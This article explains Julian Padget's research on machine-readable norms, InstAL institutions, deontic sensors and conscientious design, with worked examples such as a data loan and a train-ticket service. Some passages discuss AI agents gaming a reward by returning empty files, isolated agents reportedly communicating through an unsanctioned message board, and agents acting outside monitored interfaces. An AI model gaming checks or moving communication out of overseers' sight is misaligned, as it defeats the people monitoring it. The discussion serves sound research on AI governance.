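# Julian Padget on norms as a route to ethical, transparent and accountable AI

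## Why does Padget want the rules for AI written down outside the AI?

Julian Padget is a computer scientist at the University of Bath who works on explicit, machine-readable rules for communities of people and software. He started in symbolic computation, computer algebra and parallel and distributed systems, then moved to intelligent agents and virtual institutions in the mid-1990s, according to *Our Staff*, a page from ART-AI, Bath's doctoral centre for accountable, responsible and transparent AI. The page lists his current interests as policy modelling, legal reasoning, and the safety and transparency of both symbolic AI, which reasons with facts and rules written by people, and statistical AI, which learns patterns from data. According to a biography printed with the abstract of his 2019 Barcelona seminar, *Representing and reasoning about policy for agent-based simulation*, the common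 thread in his work is turning human requirements into verifiable descriptions that a machine can process. The University of Bath lists evidence to a parliamentary committee in March 2025 among his recent activities.

Most of this work deals with multi-agent systems, in which several agents, human or software, act and affect one another. Online shops, ride-hailing apps and multiplayer games are examples. Every such system has rules, but they are often in program code, or in habits that a developer has trained into a piece of software, where few people can read them. Padget and his co-authors want the rules to exist separately, in a form that people can read and a program can apply to the agents' actions.

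### The rules of an auction

Auctions were among Padget's first subjects in this field. In 1997 he published a paper with Juan A. Rodríguez, Pablo Noriega and Carles Sierra on an electronic auction house called FM96.5. *A π-calculus Model of a Spanish Fish Market* (Padget and Bradford, 1999) then described a fish auction in a mathematical notation for processes that exchange messages.

A norm is an explicit rule about what participants may, must or must not do, and what follows if they break it. An institution is a set of norms and a record of the current state under them. At an auction, the norms are the conditions of sale, and the record covers who has registered, which lot is being sold and who has made the highest bid so far.

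When someone in the room says "aye", they are physically only making a noise. In an auction, that noise counts as an offer to buy at the current price, just as clicking a button counts as an offer on Amazon. Both examples come from *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, a set of lecture slides by Marina De Vos (2025), Padget's colleague at Bath and frequent co-author. Under a counts-as rule like this, doing X in one setting counts as doing Y in another if and only if some condition Z holds. The resulting offer is an institutional fact, which is true only because the institution's rules make it so.

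Institutional power is the capacity to bring about an institutional fact, and it differs from permission. In *Specifying and Reasoning About Multiple Institutions* (2007), Cliffe, De Vos and Padget use a wedding to explain power. The ceremony produces a marriage only if the person conducting it has the power to marry people. Permission, in their model, means that an event can occur without causing a violation. Suppose an auction house accepts offers only from registered bidders and forbids sellers to bid on their own lots. If an unregistered passer-by calls out a bid, it has no effect on the sale because the passer-by lacks the power to bid. A registered seller who bids on her own lot has the power but lacks permission, so her bid takes effect and raises the price, but it is also recorded as a violation. Cliffe and colleagues write each obligation as an action someone must take, a deadline,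 and the violation that occurs if the deadline comes first. For example, the winning bidder must pay before the sale closes or be in default.

These ideas have a long history outside computing. Noriega, Verhagen, Padget and colleagues name four sources in *Design heuristics for ethical online institutions* (2022). The philosopher John Searle distinguishes brute reality from an institutional reality built on top of it. The economist Douglass North sees institutions as artificial constraints, the "rules of the game" for people's dealings with one another. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI, provides the idea of an institution as an interface between a collective goal and the decisions of individuals. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom offers criteria for what makes institutions last.

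### Preventing an action and penalising it

An online auction house can stop sellers from bidding on their own lots by removing the bid button from their screens. It can also leave the button there, watch for such bids and penalise them. In *Ethical Online AI Systems through Conscientious Design*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues (2021) distinguish constraints that make an action impossible from norms, which participants can breach at the risk of a sanction.

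Prevention is certain where it works, but the builder has to recognise the forbidden act in advance by its outward form. If the seller asks a friend to bid for her, the friend's click looks like anyone else's, and the auction house cannot remove the bid button for the friend without removing it for honest buyers. Detection allows exceptions and later judgement, but the harm may be complete before anyone acts, and a sanction works only if it falls on someone who minds it.

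Padget's joint papers contain two approaches that are easy to confuse, observing agents and constraining them. *Deontic Sensors* (2018), by Padget, De Vos and Page, describes a service that reports to agents how an institution interprets events, and it explicitly treats institutions as observers, not enforcers. An agent that receives the message "prohibited" can still go ahead, and an agent built without any notion of norms may discard the message. *InstAL* (2016), by Padget, Elakehal and colleagues, describes Bath's language for writing norms and also leaves the handling of violations to the participants. The papers with Noriega go further. They define an online institution as a system through which every interaction passes, and in which only actions that comply with the rules have any effect. "Governing" agents can therefore mean either reporting on their conduct or preventing prohibited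 actions from taking effect. Reporting depends much more on the agents' willingness to heed the reports.

### Hidden agency

None of this machinery is ethical in itself, since a cartel could use it to fix prices. Padget and three colleagues, including Noriega and Verhagen, made the ethical purpose explicit in 2016 in *A manifesto for conscientious design of hybrid online social systems*. They called on researchers who study norms and institutions to take responsibility for the effects of social media, online commerce and games. They feared a dilemma described by the technology writer David Collingridge, that by the time people understand the side-effects of a technology, it may be too late to control them.

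The manifesto's main complaint was about "hidden agency", meaning side-effects or functions of a system that its owner or others can exploit without the user being fully aware of them, even if the designer never intended them. Its example was the dating site OKCupid. Researchers had collected the data of 70,000 users and posted it on a public research repository. The file left out real names but included intimate details that others could link back to the users. OKCupid had the data removed on copyright grounds. The manifesto noted that it was very unclear what say the users had in any of this. Copyright is also an odd rule to rely on here, because it protects whoever owns the material and has nothing to do with the user's privacy.

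The manifesto addresses two problems: participants' decision-making is hidden from the platform, and participants cannot see what the platform makes possible. Earlier work on norms had concentrated on the first. Because of hidden agency, owners and builders must also state what information enters and leaves the system and what others may do with it. The proposed remedy is conscientious design, a method for building stakeholders' values into such systems.

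### Norms, policies, regulations, narratives, requirements

Written norms have to cover more than the etiquette of an auction if they are to bind owners as well as users. In the slides for his Barcelona seminar, Padget (2019) marked norms, policies, regulations, narratives and requirements as equivalent. He defined a norm as a constraint on action in a context, and an institution as a set of norms. On that definition, a data-protection law, a company's purchasing policy and a software specification all have the same form, and one set of tools can represent them all.

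The equation is useful, but it holds better for the form of these things than for their function. De Vos writes in her slides that specifying an institution differs from ordinary software engineering because the purpose is to separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour and to attach sanctions, not to capture requirements. Software that fails a requirement is defective, but an auction in which a bidder breaks a norm may be working as its designers planned, recording the breach and penalising the bidder.

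Padget also wrote that each formal model of a policy is unfortunately "just another program". His seminar included a model of water-treatment rules with an event called "illegalDischarge". The computer treats that name as a string of characters, and its meaning in the model depends on how the programmer read the policy. Writing a rule down outside the AI lets people check that reading against the original text, but somebody still has to do the checking.

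### The argument in four steps

The same slides list reasons for modelling policies at all, among them safer AI, explainable AI, and human accountability and responsibility. They are headings, without the reasoning that would connect them. Assembled from several of the joint papers, the argument runs like this:

1. Participants come from different makers, may be incompetent or malevolent, and cannot be inspected by the system they join. The texts state this plainly. It is among the manifesto's assumptions, and Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues, in *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions* (2023), give it as the reason why participants need governing.
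2. People can still write rules about observable actions and check conduct against them. The texts state this too. Padget, Elakehal and colleagues take observable events as a sound basis for modelling physical and computer systems alike.
3. Rules that people can read give everyone a shared standard for judging an action and for explaining the verdict. The 2021 article states the first part, asking for "mutually comprehensible representations of human authored policies". The move from a readable rule to an explanation of conduct is partly reconstruction.
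4. Given such rules and a record of events, an investigator can trace responsibility to the people who wrote the rules, ran the system or broke the rules. This step is mostly reconstruction. Padget's slides name accountability as an aim, and the 2023 paper identifies an owner, a builder and users behind every online institution, but neither divides the blame among them.

Artikis and Sergot, working in Athens and London, share the opening premise. They describe open systems as ones whose agents come from parties with competing interests and whose internal states nobody else can access. They too conclude that designers must specify permissions, obligations and institutional powers. Such participants are called opaque agents, and the opacity need not be technical. A trading firm may understand its own bidding software perfectly and still refuse to show it to the auctioneer. Better methods for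 looking inside AI models would help the firm, but they would help the auctioneer only if the firm agreed to share the results. Human bidders are opaque in the same sense, so one set of rules can cover both people and software.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which is also easier to doubt. Some misconduct leaves no distinctive trace in what a system records. If three dealers agree over breakfast not to compete, the auction house sees two people staying silent, which breaks no rule. A footnote in the manifesto touches on a similar problem in a television game show whose players form coalitions to cast a joint vote. The designer can offer a joint vote and leave the bargaining behind it unregulated, or bring the bargaining onto the platform and regulate that too. Written norms can therefore cover only what the system can observe. Extending what it observes means watching people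 more closely, which is hard to reconcile with the privacy that the manifesto also aims to protect.

The fourth step needs a record of which version of each rule was in force and who wrote it, as well as a log of who did what. If a programmer misread the law when writing a rule, a blameless participant will appear in the log as an offender, and an investigator will need that record to trace the fault to the rule's author. Padget's slides end with open questions about such records, including how to record policy states for audit and which copy of a revised policy is the master.

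### The case for training the agent instead

The alternative is to put good conduct inside the agent. Developers of current AI models do this largely by training, rewarding or demonstrating the behaviour they want until the model produces it reliably. At its best, this has large advantages over an external rulebook. A trained disposition goes wherever the agent goes, including places no institution monitors. It can handle situations that no rule-writer foresaw, and it can follow the purpose of a rule where the wording is inadequate. It also works before the agent acts, whereas a record of violations comes afterwards. In the case of the dealers at breakfast, an honest bidding agent would refuse to join the ring, which reading the auction log could not prevent. External norms also depend partly on such dispositions. *Deontic Sensors* concedes that an agent can ignore a prohibition, so a norm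 without a gate or an effective sanction will influence only agents built to take notice of it.

Padget and his co-authors do not reject building values into the agent itself. *Deontic Sensors* opens by observing that norms can sit within agents, in separate institutions, or in a blend of the two. The 2023 paper lists learned behaviour as one of three ways to engineer values into an artificial agent, alongside reactive behaviour and explicit reasoning about values. They add the perspective of someone who has to run a community of other people's agents. An auction house cannot retrain a bidder's software and has only the maker's word for how it was trained, but it can publish its rules and hold every bidder to them, however well trained. A maker's claim to have trained a well-behaved agent is also easier to test when there is an independent standard of good behaviour.

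Recent writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, also supports working outside the agent. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that treating alignment as purely an engineering problem ignores who gets to set a system's objectives and who bears the risk when they fail. It calls for institutional mechanisms for oversight, participation and challenge. But it also denies that agreement on procedures can settle the matter, because differences in power, expertise and access to information give some people more influence over the design than others. That objection applies to written norms as much as to training, since an auction house could publish all its rules and apply them to everyone without error, and the rules might still favour the house.

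## How can a written norm monitor and explain what a machine does?

An auction house that has published its rules still needs a way to apply them to each bid as it arrives. With InstAL (Institutional Action Language), a designer writes norms like these in a restricted, English-like notation, a translator turns them into a logic program, and a solver works out what each event counts as under the norms.

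### The formal model

The language rests on a mathematical model with five parts. Corapi, Russo and colleagues (2011), in *Normative Design using Inductive Learning*, a paper that De Vos and Padget co-wrote, give it as

N = ⟨E, F, C, G, I⟩

- **E** is the set of events. Exogenous events, such as a click, happen in the outside world. Normative events exist only under the rules, and are either institutional actions, such as a valid bid, or violations.
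- **F** is the set of fluents, which are facts that can start and stop being true. They comprise powers, permissions, obligations and "domain" facts particular to the institution, such as who owns a lot. A fluent is true if it is in the current state and false if it is absent.
- **G**, the generation relation, implements counts-as rules. It has the form G : X × E → 2^E_norm, meaning that a condition X on the current state and an event together yield a set of normative events.
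- **C**, the consequence relation, has the form C : X × E → 2^F × 2^F. A condition and an event yield two sets of fluents, those that the event initiates and those that it terminates.
- **I** is the set of fluents that hold at the start.

Each exogenous event moves the institution to a new state in three steps. First, G gives every normative event that follows from it, directly or through other events, except those that lack power. Next, the model adds a violation for each event that lacked permission and for each obligation whose deadline has arrived. Finally, C gives the fluents to add and remove, and the rest carry over unchanged. InstAL has no separate notation for prohibition. Anything not permitted is forbidden, so a designer must list everything participants may do.

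### A data loan as a logic program

The following example is an invented illustration. A software agent called "bot" borrows datasets from an archive and must return each one before a due date. In slightly simplified InstAL, with A standing for any agent and D and X for any datasets, the rules might read:

```
borrow(A,D)    generates  intBorrow(A,D) if registered(A)
intBorrow(A,D) initiates  onLoan(A,D),
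                          obl(intReturn(A,D), dueDate, overdue(A,D))
return(A,D)    generates  intReturn(A,D) if onLoan(A,D)
intReturn(A,D) terminates onLoan(A,D)
overdue(A,D)   terminates pow(intBorrow(A,X))
```

The "generates" rules belong to G and the others to C. The term beginning "obl" is an obligation that lists its action, deadline and violation in that order. The last rule is a sanction that takes away a late borrower's power to borrow anything else.

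The translator turns these lines into answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which the programmer describes what a solution must satisfy and a solver finds every set of facts that fits. The first line becomes:

```
occurred(intBorrow(A,D),T) ← occurred(borrow(A,D),T),
    holdsat(pow(intBorrow(A,D)),T), holdsat(registered(A),T)
```

In words, a valid loan occurs at time T if the agent requests to borrow at T, has the power to borrow, and is on the register. The translator adds a standard set of rules to carry fluents forward and produce violations, and another set to put one observed event at each time step. *Legal Modelling and Reasoning using Institutions* (De Vos, Padget and Satoh, 2011) cites a proof that the translation is sound and complete. This means the program derives exactly what the formal model implies, though the designer may still have written the wrong rules.

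Given a complete sequence of events, or trace, the solver returns a single answer set, which lists every event that occurred and every fluent that held at each step. Corapi and colleagues note that the time this takes grows only in proportion to the number of steps. If some events are missing, the solver fills the gaps in every possible way. That problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases, and the number of answer sets can grow exponentially with the number of events. Monitoring a running system therefore takes little computation, while searching all possible futures for a loophole can take a great deal.

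For the data loan, suppose that every event has permission and that the archive observes four events in turn.

| Observed event | What it causes | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | bot is on the register and has the power to borrow and to return |
| borrow(bot, records) | intBorrow(bot, records) | as before, plus: records on loan to bot; obligation to return them before dueDate |
| dueDate | overdue(bot, records), a violation | records still on loan; obligation over; power to borrow gone |
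| borrow(bot, maps) | nothing | no change |
| return(bot, records) | intReturn(bot, records) | records no longer on loan; power to borrow still gone |

To explain the violation, an investigator works backwards. When the due date arrived, the bot was obliged to return the records and had not done so. It had that obligation because a valid loan creates one. The loan was valid because the bot asked for the records while it was on the register and had the power to borrow. The bot was later refused the maps because the overdue violation had ended its power to borrow.

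An answer set lists facts without the reasoning that connects them, so a person or another program has to reconstruct that reasoning. De Vos and colleagues found the raw output hard to read and used diagrams of successive states instead. InstAL also has no clock, so something outside the institution has to send the due date as an event, and if that event is never sent, the bot is never counted as late.

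### A model of Japanese contract law

An obligation in InstAL ends when its deadline passes, whether or not anyone has met it. In the data loan, the bot therefore has no duty to return the records after the due date unless the designer writes a further rule. In a model of Japanese contract law, De Vos and colleagues dealt with this by having a reminder create a second obligation with its own deadline.

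In their test case, a buyer paid one million yen for a piece of jewellery that the seller failed to hand over. The buyer demanded delivery within two weeks, received nothing, and cancelled the contract. The solver's answer set contained violations by the seller and none by the buyer, so the cancellation was valid.

The verdict is right, but the rules behind it are looser than the law. The article of the civil code that the paper reproduces lets a party cancel only after demanding performance and allowing a reasonable period for it. In the model, the buyer gains the power and permission to cancel as soon as the seller misses the first deadline, and the published trace shows both in place before the reminder. The model would therefore also find no violation if the buyer cancelled at once without demanding performance. A lawyer could spot the problem in a few lines of InstAL, but the solver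 would not report it unless somebody thought to check for it.

Corapi and colleagues built a tool for asking such questions systematically. The designer supplies sample traces with the outcomes they should have, and if the rules don't produce those outcomes, a learning program proposes the smallest changes that would. They tried it on a file-sharing club whose members had to share a piece of a file before downloading another, with an exemption for VIPs. The draft rules had a wrong variable, lacked the exemption and never defined misuse. The first proposal still produced unwanted violations because the designer's sample had not ruled them out. After the designer revised the sample to exclude them, the program corrected all three faults in 23 seconds on a desktop computer. The method finds only faults that the samples expose, and a person still chooses among the proposed revisions.

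### Norms as sensor readings

Padget and colleagues' 2016 chapter on InstAL describes two uses for the institution while a system is running, besides keeping a record. As a monitor, it notifies agents of new obligations as they arise. As an oracle, it answers queries about actions an agent has not yet taken, such as whether a planned sequence would break a rule.

Most software that supports norms builds them into one platform for running agents, so they are unavailable on other platforms. The deontic sensor, which Padget and colleagues proposed in 2018, moves the norms into a separate web service. The service needs only four operations: create a model from a set of rules, create an instance of it for particular participants, submit a query such as a new event, and read the result. The agent platform reports its agents' actions to the service and passes the answers back to them in the same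 way as readings about their surroundings. The agents do not have to be designed for the service, which works regardless of how they make decisions.

An agent can receive a message that an action is permitted, prohibited, or required, possibly by a deadline. In the paper's demonstration, an agent called Alice wants to perform an action that two institutions prohibit. She applies to the first for a permit and receives one permission and one prohibition. She then applies to the second, receives two permissions, and acts. Each message names the institution that sent it, so Alice can tell which permit she still lacks.

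Padget and colleagues validated their web version of InstAL with the language's existing suite of about 1,300 tests. They also timed it between a laptop and a distant server, averaging over 100 runs. The time per query fell from 0.273 for a batch of two queries to 0.0140 for a batch of 250, because larger batches spread the network connection time over more queries. The text gives these figures in milliseconds, but the tables have no unit, and seconds seem more plausible over a wide-area network. With 25 simulated agents sending ten queries each, the whole exchange took 4.38 in the same unit. The experiments measured the service's speed and did not test whether agents that receive such messages break fewer rules.

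An outside body could examine and certify a published norm service once, and many platforms could then use it. The paper says that the design opens a route to this, but it reports no actual certification. An inspector would also have to certify the connection between platform and service, because the service keeps no running record. The agent platform has to track the current state, and it decides which events to report and under what names. If an archive reported a corrupted upload as a "return", the service would give an answer that was correct for a return but not for what had actually happened.

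### Agents that learn

This arrangement does not depend on how an agent reaches its decisions. The archive receives the same borrow requests and records the same missed due date whether a large neural network or a ten-line script controls the bot. One inspection at the outset is not enough, because the maker may retrain the network at any time. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) similarly contrasts automated checks of building regulations, which test a design once before construction, with the continuous checks needed for autonomous agents that make decisions every day.

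Getting a learned agent to heed norms is harder than monitoring it. Alice obeys because her programmer gave her an explicit plan for each prohibition, which a learned agent lacks. There are at least two other ways to influence a learned agent. A platform could put the message into the text that a language model reads before acting, though the model might ignore it. Or a developer could use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and reduce the reward whenever the institution records a breach. This would give the agent a reason to comply, but only with the rule as the institution applies it. If the archive accepts any upload as a return, the bot may learn to send back an empty file. *Deontic Sensors* tests neither approach, since its demonstration agent follows hand-written plans.

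Padget and De Vos led a project called "A model and architecture for multi-context, value-aware agents" from June 2023 to March 2024. The University of Bath lists its title and dates but no findings. De Vos has since worked on a related problem with McKinlay, Hoffmann and other colleagues. *CAVA*, a paper they wrote without Padget, proposes a method for agents that must take account of context and conflicting values.

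Other researchers have begun to apply the older work on norms to agents built on language models. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts the explicit, verifiable norms of classic multi-agent systems with the norms of language-model agents, which developers mostly leave implicit in prompts and training. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) finds that most current systems treat agents as self-contained, without explicit norms or institutions, and recommends adding both.

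*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) objects that people have to encode formal norms by hand and that the approach copes poorly with changing, real-world settings. It suggests that language models could reason about norms directly. That would save labour, but an auditor could no longer trace a verdict step by step to a written rule. It might be safer for a language model to draft the rules, a person to check them and a solver to apply them. Padget and colleagues considered something similar in 2016, when they admitted that writing InstAL takes substantial knowledge of logic and asked whether language-processing software could produce a first draft from the text of a policy.

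### Explaining the verdict and explaining the agent

In Padget's model of water-treatment rules, the trace can show why an action broke the rules. In the sample run, one plant treats a batch of waste water and discharges it, and another discharges a batch untreated. Both discharges are illegal. The trace gives "high_mercury" as the reason for the first and "untreated" for the second, so the first plant's operator can see that treatment was not enough. These reasons appear because Padget wrote rules to record them. Without those rules, the verdicts would be the same but with less explanation.

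The steps in this kind of explanation are the ones that produced the verdict, whereas a language model's account of its own behaviour may be plausible but wrong. The explanation also gives the accused something to dispute. In *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, the report of a 2025 seminar, De Vos, Fornara and colleagues note that an agent's deviation may be justified if the computational policy left out something that the original, informal policy allowed. A participant can make that argument only if they can read the rule.

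But the trace shows only why the act was a violation, not why the agent committed it. The bot may have missed the due date because its network connection failed, because its owner told it to keep the records, or because it had learned that lateness has little consequence. The archive's record would be the same in all three cases. If a log shows that the platform delivered a reminder beforehand, an investigator can rule out the excuse that nobody told the bot. Anything further requires evidence from inside the agent or from its maker. An auctioneer deciding whether to exclude a bidder may need only the verdict, but a developer trying to prevent the next breach needs to know the cause.

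### Actions that bypass the institution

The archive, like the auction house whose bidders colluded over breakfast, can monitor only the events that reach it. If the bot copies the records to another server and then returns them on time, the trace shows no violation. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Norms attached only to the approved interface would not have covered that channel.

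Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, studied a related mismatch, between what the rules empower an agent to do and what it can do in practice. In their example, a broker who holds goods for an owner goes bankrupt. He loses the power to sell the goods but still has them and can hand them to a buyer. They call this an illegitimate ability. The bot would have one too if its password for the archive's storage still worked after it lost the power to borrow. Marino and colleagues credit InstAL with linking physical events to institutional ones, but say it leaves the relation between duties and practical abilities implicit. They propose modelling the practical process alongside the rules and searching the combined model for mismatches before the system runs. The search covers only the actions the modeller has listed, so it would find the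 working password if the model included storage access, but would miss a message board that nobody had thought of.

The design method Padget developed with Noriega, Verhagen and d'Inverno offers a stronger reply. Its integrity condition requires the builder to ensure that participants cannot get around the rules. On this view, an unapproved channel is a defect, and the builder is accountable for it. That is a sensible place to put the responsibility, but it turns a question about norms into one about computer security, where the builder has to find every opening because an agent needs only one. The duty also ends at the edge of the system, so once the bot has legitimately downloaded the records, securing the archive's interface does not control what happens to the copy.

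## How are values turned into norms, and can the result be checked?

Conscientious design is a method for choosing an institution's rules. The choice matters because an archive, for example, can apply its lending rules without error and still have the wrong rules. Noriega, Padget and colleagues introduced the method in their 2016 manifesto and developed it in papers published from 2021 to 2023. Designers start from what people care about, such as privacy or reliable service, and work towards rules and measurements precise enough to build into an online institution. The method draws on value-sensitive design, an older approach in which designers identify early the values of everyone a technology affects.

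Three groups always take part: the owner who commissions and runs the system, the engineers who build it, and the users. Regulators, banks and others who are affected by the system without using it count as indirect stakeholders.

### Three categories of value

The method sorts values into three categories, which Noriega and colleagues set out most fully in 2021:

- **Thoroughness** is technical quality, such as correct, reliable and secure software.
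- **Mindfulness** concerns effects on people that developers often overlook, including who owns their data and how much of their attention the system demands.
- **Responsibility** concerns what the system owes its owner, its users and outsiders, such as accountability and a clear allocation of liability.

The boundaries between the categories are loose. Accessibility appears under both thoroughness and mindfulness. The avoidance of hidden agency, the manifesto's main concern, appears under mindfulness in 2016 and under responsibility in 2021. This matters little if designers use the categories as a checklist, as the 2022 paper recommends. If a railway's designers had listed only reliable software and clear liability, they would see that they had nothing under mindfulness and would know to ask passengers about comfort.

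### The WIT pattern

Designers also need to know where in the system a value applies. The WIT pattern describes a system from three sides: the part of the world it serves (W), the institution's rules (I) and the technology that runs them (T). The 2016 version had three relations between these sides, and the 2021 version has six, one in each direction between each pair.

Noriega and colleagues use Uber as an example. A passenger signals in the app that a pick-up is not happening. The system ignores the signal if the driver is about to arrive, and otherwise tells the passenger that another driver is on the way. With some invented details, the six links work like this:

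| Link | Direction | In the Uber example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | W to I | The rules recognise bookings, pick-ups and the car's distance, and leave out everything else about the street |
| Specification | I to T | The rule about late drivers tells programmers what to build |
| Implementation | T to I | Programmers document how the code carries out the rule, for example by treating "about to arrive" as under two minutes away |
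| Input | W to T | The passenger taps the screen |
| Output | T to W | The passenger's phone shows that another driver is coming |
| Grounding | I to W | A second car drives to the passenger |

A value can be lost at any of these links. If programmers define "about to arrive" as twenty minutes away, the written rule is still reasonable, but passengers wait in the rain.

Noriega and colleagues' 2023 paper defines three conditions that the finished system has to meet. Cohesiveness means that actions and events correspond one to one across the three sides, and that a change in the state of one changes the others. An archive that logs a corrupted upload as a "return" fails this condition. Integrity requires that only admitted participants get an interface, that the interfaces work correctly, that nothing corrupts the data, and that no information enters or leaves except what the institution requests,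 admits or emits. Compatibility means the system fits the technical standards, the law, and the social and economic practices around it.

### Interpreting, implementing and assessing a value

The 2021 article divides the work on each value into three stages. In interpretation, designers decide what the value means in the system, either by describing behaviour that upholds it or by choosing indicators that reflect it. In implementation, they build in ways to promote it. In assessment, they determine how far the system achieves it.

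The 2023 paper lists three instruments for the second stage. Designers can change which actions are available, write norms about those actions, or give participants information that may influence their decisions. The 2021 article describes Uber's "fairness" norm, which assigns a rider the closest available car but gives priority to cars with higher customer ratings. Whether this norm is fair depends largely on how fairness is interpreted, and a new driver with few ratings could call it unfair.

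For example, players of the online game League of Legends have no part in that first stage. Players are often abusive to temporary teammates, which spoils the game for others. According to Noriega and colleagues, the company first used selected players as a jury to judge complaints. It then introduced automated penalties, which critics faulted for a lack of transparency. Later it let players honour teammates for good conduct, with badges and in-game rewards. Critics still object that the company alone decides what breaks the rules, so players have no say in how to assess the value of "fun".

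### Alignment as a measurement

To check the result, the 2023 paper assumes that designers can measure how well a system supports a value by looking at "the state of the world", an assumption it calls the Objective Stance. People who hold a value prefer some states of affairs to others, and the state of an online institution is a finite set of observable facts, so designers can set the preferred states as goals and measure how far the current state satisfies them. "The world" here means only the facts that the institution tracks, so an effect that nobody has arranged to observe cannot count for or against alignment.

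In slightly adapted notation, the parts are:

- **The institutional state**, s_t ∈ S = D₁ × … × Dₙ. At time t, the state has one entry for each fact the institution tracks, and Dᵢ is the set of values that fact i can take.
- **A satisfaction function** for each goal g, f_g : S → ℝ. It gives every possible state a score for how well that state satisfies the goal.
- **An aspiration level** for each goal, a_g. The system meets the goal when f_g(s_t) ≥ a_g.
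- **An aggregation function** for each value v, which combines the scores of its goals: F_v(s) = A_v(f_g₁(s), …, f_gₖ(s)). The system satisfies the value when F_v(s_t) reaches the value's own aspiration level, a_v.

An action α turns a state s into a new state α(s), so its effect on a goal g is f_g(α(s)) − f_g(s). Designers can use this difference to decide which actions to encourage or discourage, and to see when an action that helps one goal harms another.

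Noriega and colleagues let the stakeholders choose the aggregation function, and this choice can determine the result. If A_v is an average, a high score on one goal can make up for failure on another. If A_v is the minimum, every goal has to reach the required level.

The paper then combines assessments of effectiveness, adequacy and acceptability. Effectiveness is whether the instruments achieve the goals, according to the measures everyone agreed on. Adequacy is a comparison of the instruments' costs and side-effects, which may differ between two equally effective sets of rules. For acceptability, each stakeholder judges the instruments by their own values, which may differ from the agreed ones. In the paper, "provably aligned" means that people can establish alignment informally but objectively, so it need not involve a mathematical proof.

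### Easyrider

Noriega and colleagues (2022) illustrate the method with Easyrider, an imaginary service for selling train tickets online. Its owner is a railway company that wants to fill its trains. Its users are human passengers and software agents that act as travel agencies, buying tickets to resell. For several values, the researchers start with the value's name and work through to a threshold.

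One of these values is flexibility, which passengers want. The designers interpret it as being able to buy a ticket at the last minute or change plans. They represent it with a norm that lets passengers buy or return a ticket until five minutes before departure, and with ticket machines at stations, which make a new action available. The observable sign is the number of tickets sold close to departure, and the threshold is more than 10% of sales.

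The railway also wants an adequate return on its investment. The designers measure this by how full the carriages are, with a threshold of between 60% and 80% of seats. Above that range, the trains may earn more but become uncomfortable. The means include attractive fares, marketing and a procedure for adding carriages when needed. To promote a third value, support for sustainable development, the railway uses banners to inform customers about the benefits of rail travel and a poll to measure whether they have taken the message in.

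Noriega and colleagues do not prescribe a notation for the norms, and InstAL is one way to run them. They give no monthly results for Easyrider, so the following figures are invented. Suppose the railway offers 100,000 seats in a month and sells 52,000 tickets, each for one seat. Passengers buy 7,280 of those tickets in the last hour before departure, a period the designers count as late.

| Value | Threshold | Invented result | Verdict |
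|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Late purchases above 10% of sales | 7,280 of 52,000, or 14% | Pass |
| Return on investment | 60% to 80% of seats occupied | 52,000 of 100,000, or 52% | Fail |

When stakeholders are not satisfied with the alignment, the designers go back through the earlier steps of the method until the stakeholders are. The step before measurement is representation, where the designers turned the value into rules and procedures. The procedure adds carriages to busy trains but does not remove any from quiet ones. If the designers amend it and the railway runs 80,000 seats for the same passengers, occupancy rises to 65% and the value passes. If that did not work, they would go back another step and ask whether occupancy was a good interpretation of return on investment.

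The amended procedure is effective, but the other two assessments might still count against it. The adequacy assessment would include the cost of moving carriages, and passengers who care about comfort might find the shorter trains unacceptable. An average of 65% could also mean that half the carriages are full and the other half are at 30%, which the paper's threshold would expose because it applies to each carriage. The paper also proposes rating combinations of crowding and seating pattern on a scale from "unacceptable" to "very satisfactory", because even a few passengers are not well served if they are all stuck at the back of a carriage.

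### What the uHelp trials tested

Easyrider is presented as a "toy example", and its heuristics as work in progress. The closest thing to a real test is uHelp, a phone app for mutual help among parents, developed at the research institute near Barcelona where Noriega works. The 2016 manifesto uses uHelp to illustrate conscientious design and reports that a prototype had already been field-tested with users.

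The manifesto lists values that such a community might want, including safety, privacy, trust and reciprocity. The app turns trust into a rule about who receives a request. Osman, Rosell and colleagues (2023) explain in *uHelp* that someone asking for help sets a minimum level of trust and a maximum distance through their network of friends. The app calculates trust in the person at the end of a chain of friends as the lowest level of trust along that chain. Suppose a mother needs someone to collect her child from school and sets the minimum at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. She trusts Ana at 0.9, and Ana trusts Ben at 0.6. The app puts the mother's trust in Ben at 0.6, so it sends the request to Ana but not to Ben.

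Before building the app, Osman and colleagues met 18 volunteers from a community of single parents in Barcelona. The parents liked the idea, asked for more types of request and wanted the trust and friendship levels to be tied to each task. This is good evidence that consulting users changed the design. But when the same volunteers tried the finished app, they needed reminding how requests spread through the network, and the researchers concluded that the app was not intuitive enough. They then asked the parents to use it for a month and built a dashboard to track completed tasks, expired requests and other indicators. The article gives no figures from the dashboard, and its main finding is that the app needed a better interface.

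*Understanding Help as a Commons* (Poblet and Sierra, 2020) reports a two-month pilot with single parents in Catalonia, which may or may not be the same trial. The community grew from about 70 families to 267 members as parents invited people they knew. This growth shows that parents were willing to recruit others, but not how often anyone got help or whether the app made help safer or fairer. *uHelp* (2024), a leaflet from CSIC, the Spanish national research council, offers the app for licensing or joint development but gives no trial results.

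These trials did not test conscientious design as it stood in 2023, because nobody set aspiration levels for the parents' values, measured the values against those levels and revised the app when one fell short. A proper test would also need a comparison, such as a similar app built by ordinary methods. Without such a test, the case for the method rests on its reasoning and the worked example.

### Good numbers and a failing value

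An indicator can meet its target while the value it represents declines. Suppose Easyrider's tickets cost £20 on average, so that 52,000 sales bring in £1,040,000. Instead of removing carriages, the railway offers large discounts for early booking and sells 70,000 tickets at an average of £14. Occupancy reaches 70%, well within the range, so the railway passes its test for return on investment, even though it is running the same trains and its income has fallen to £980,000.

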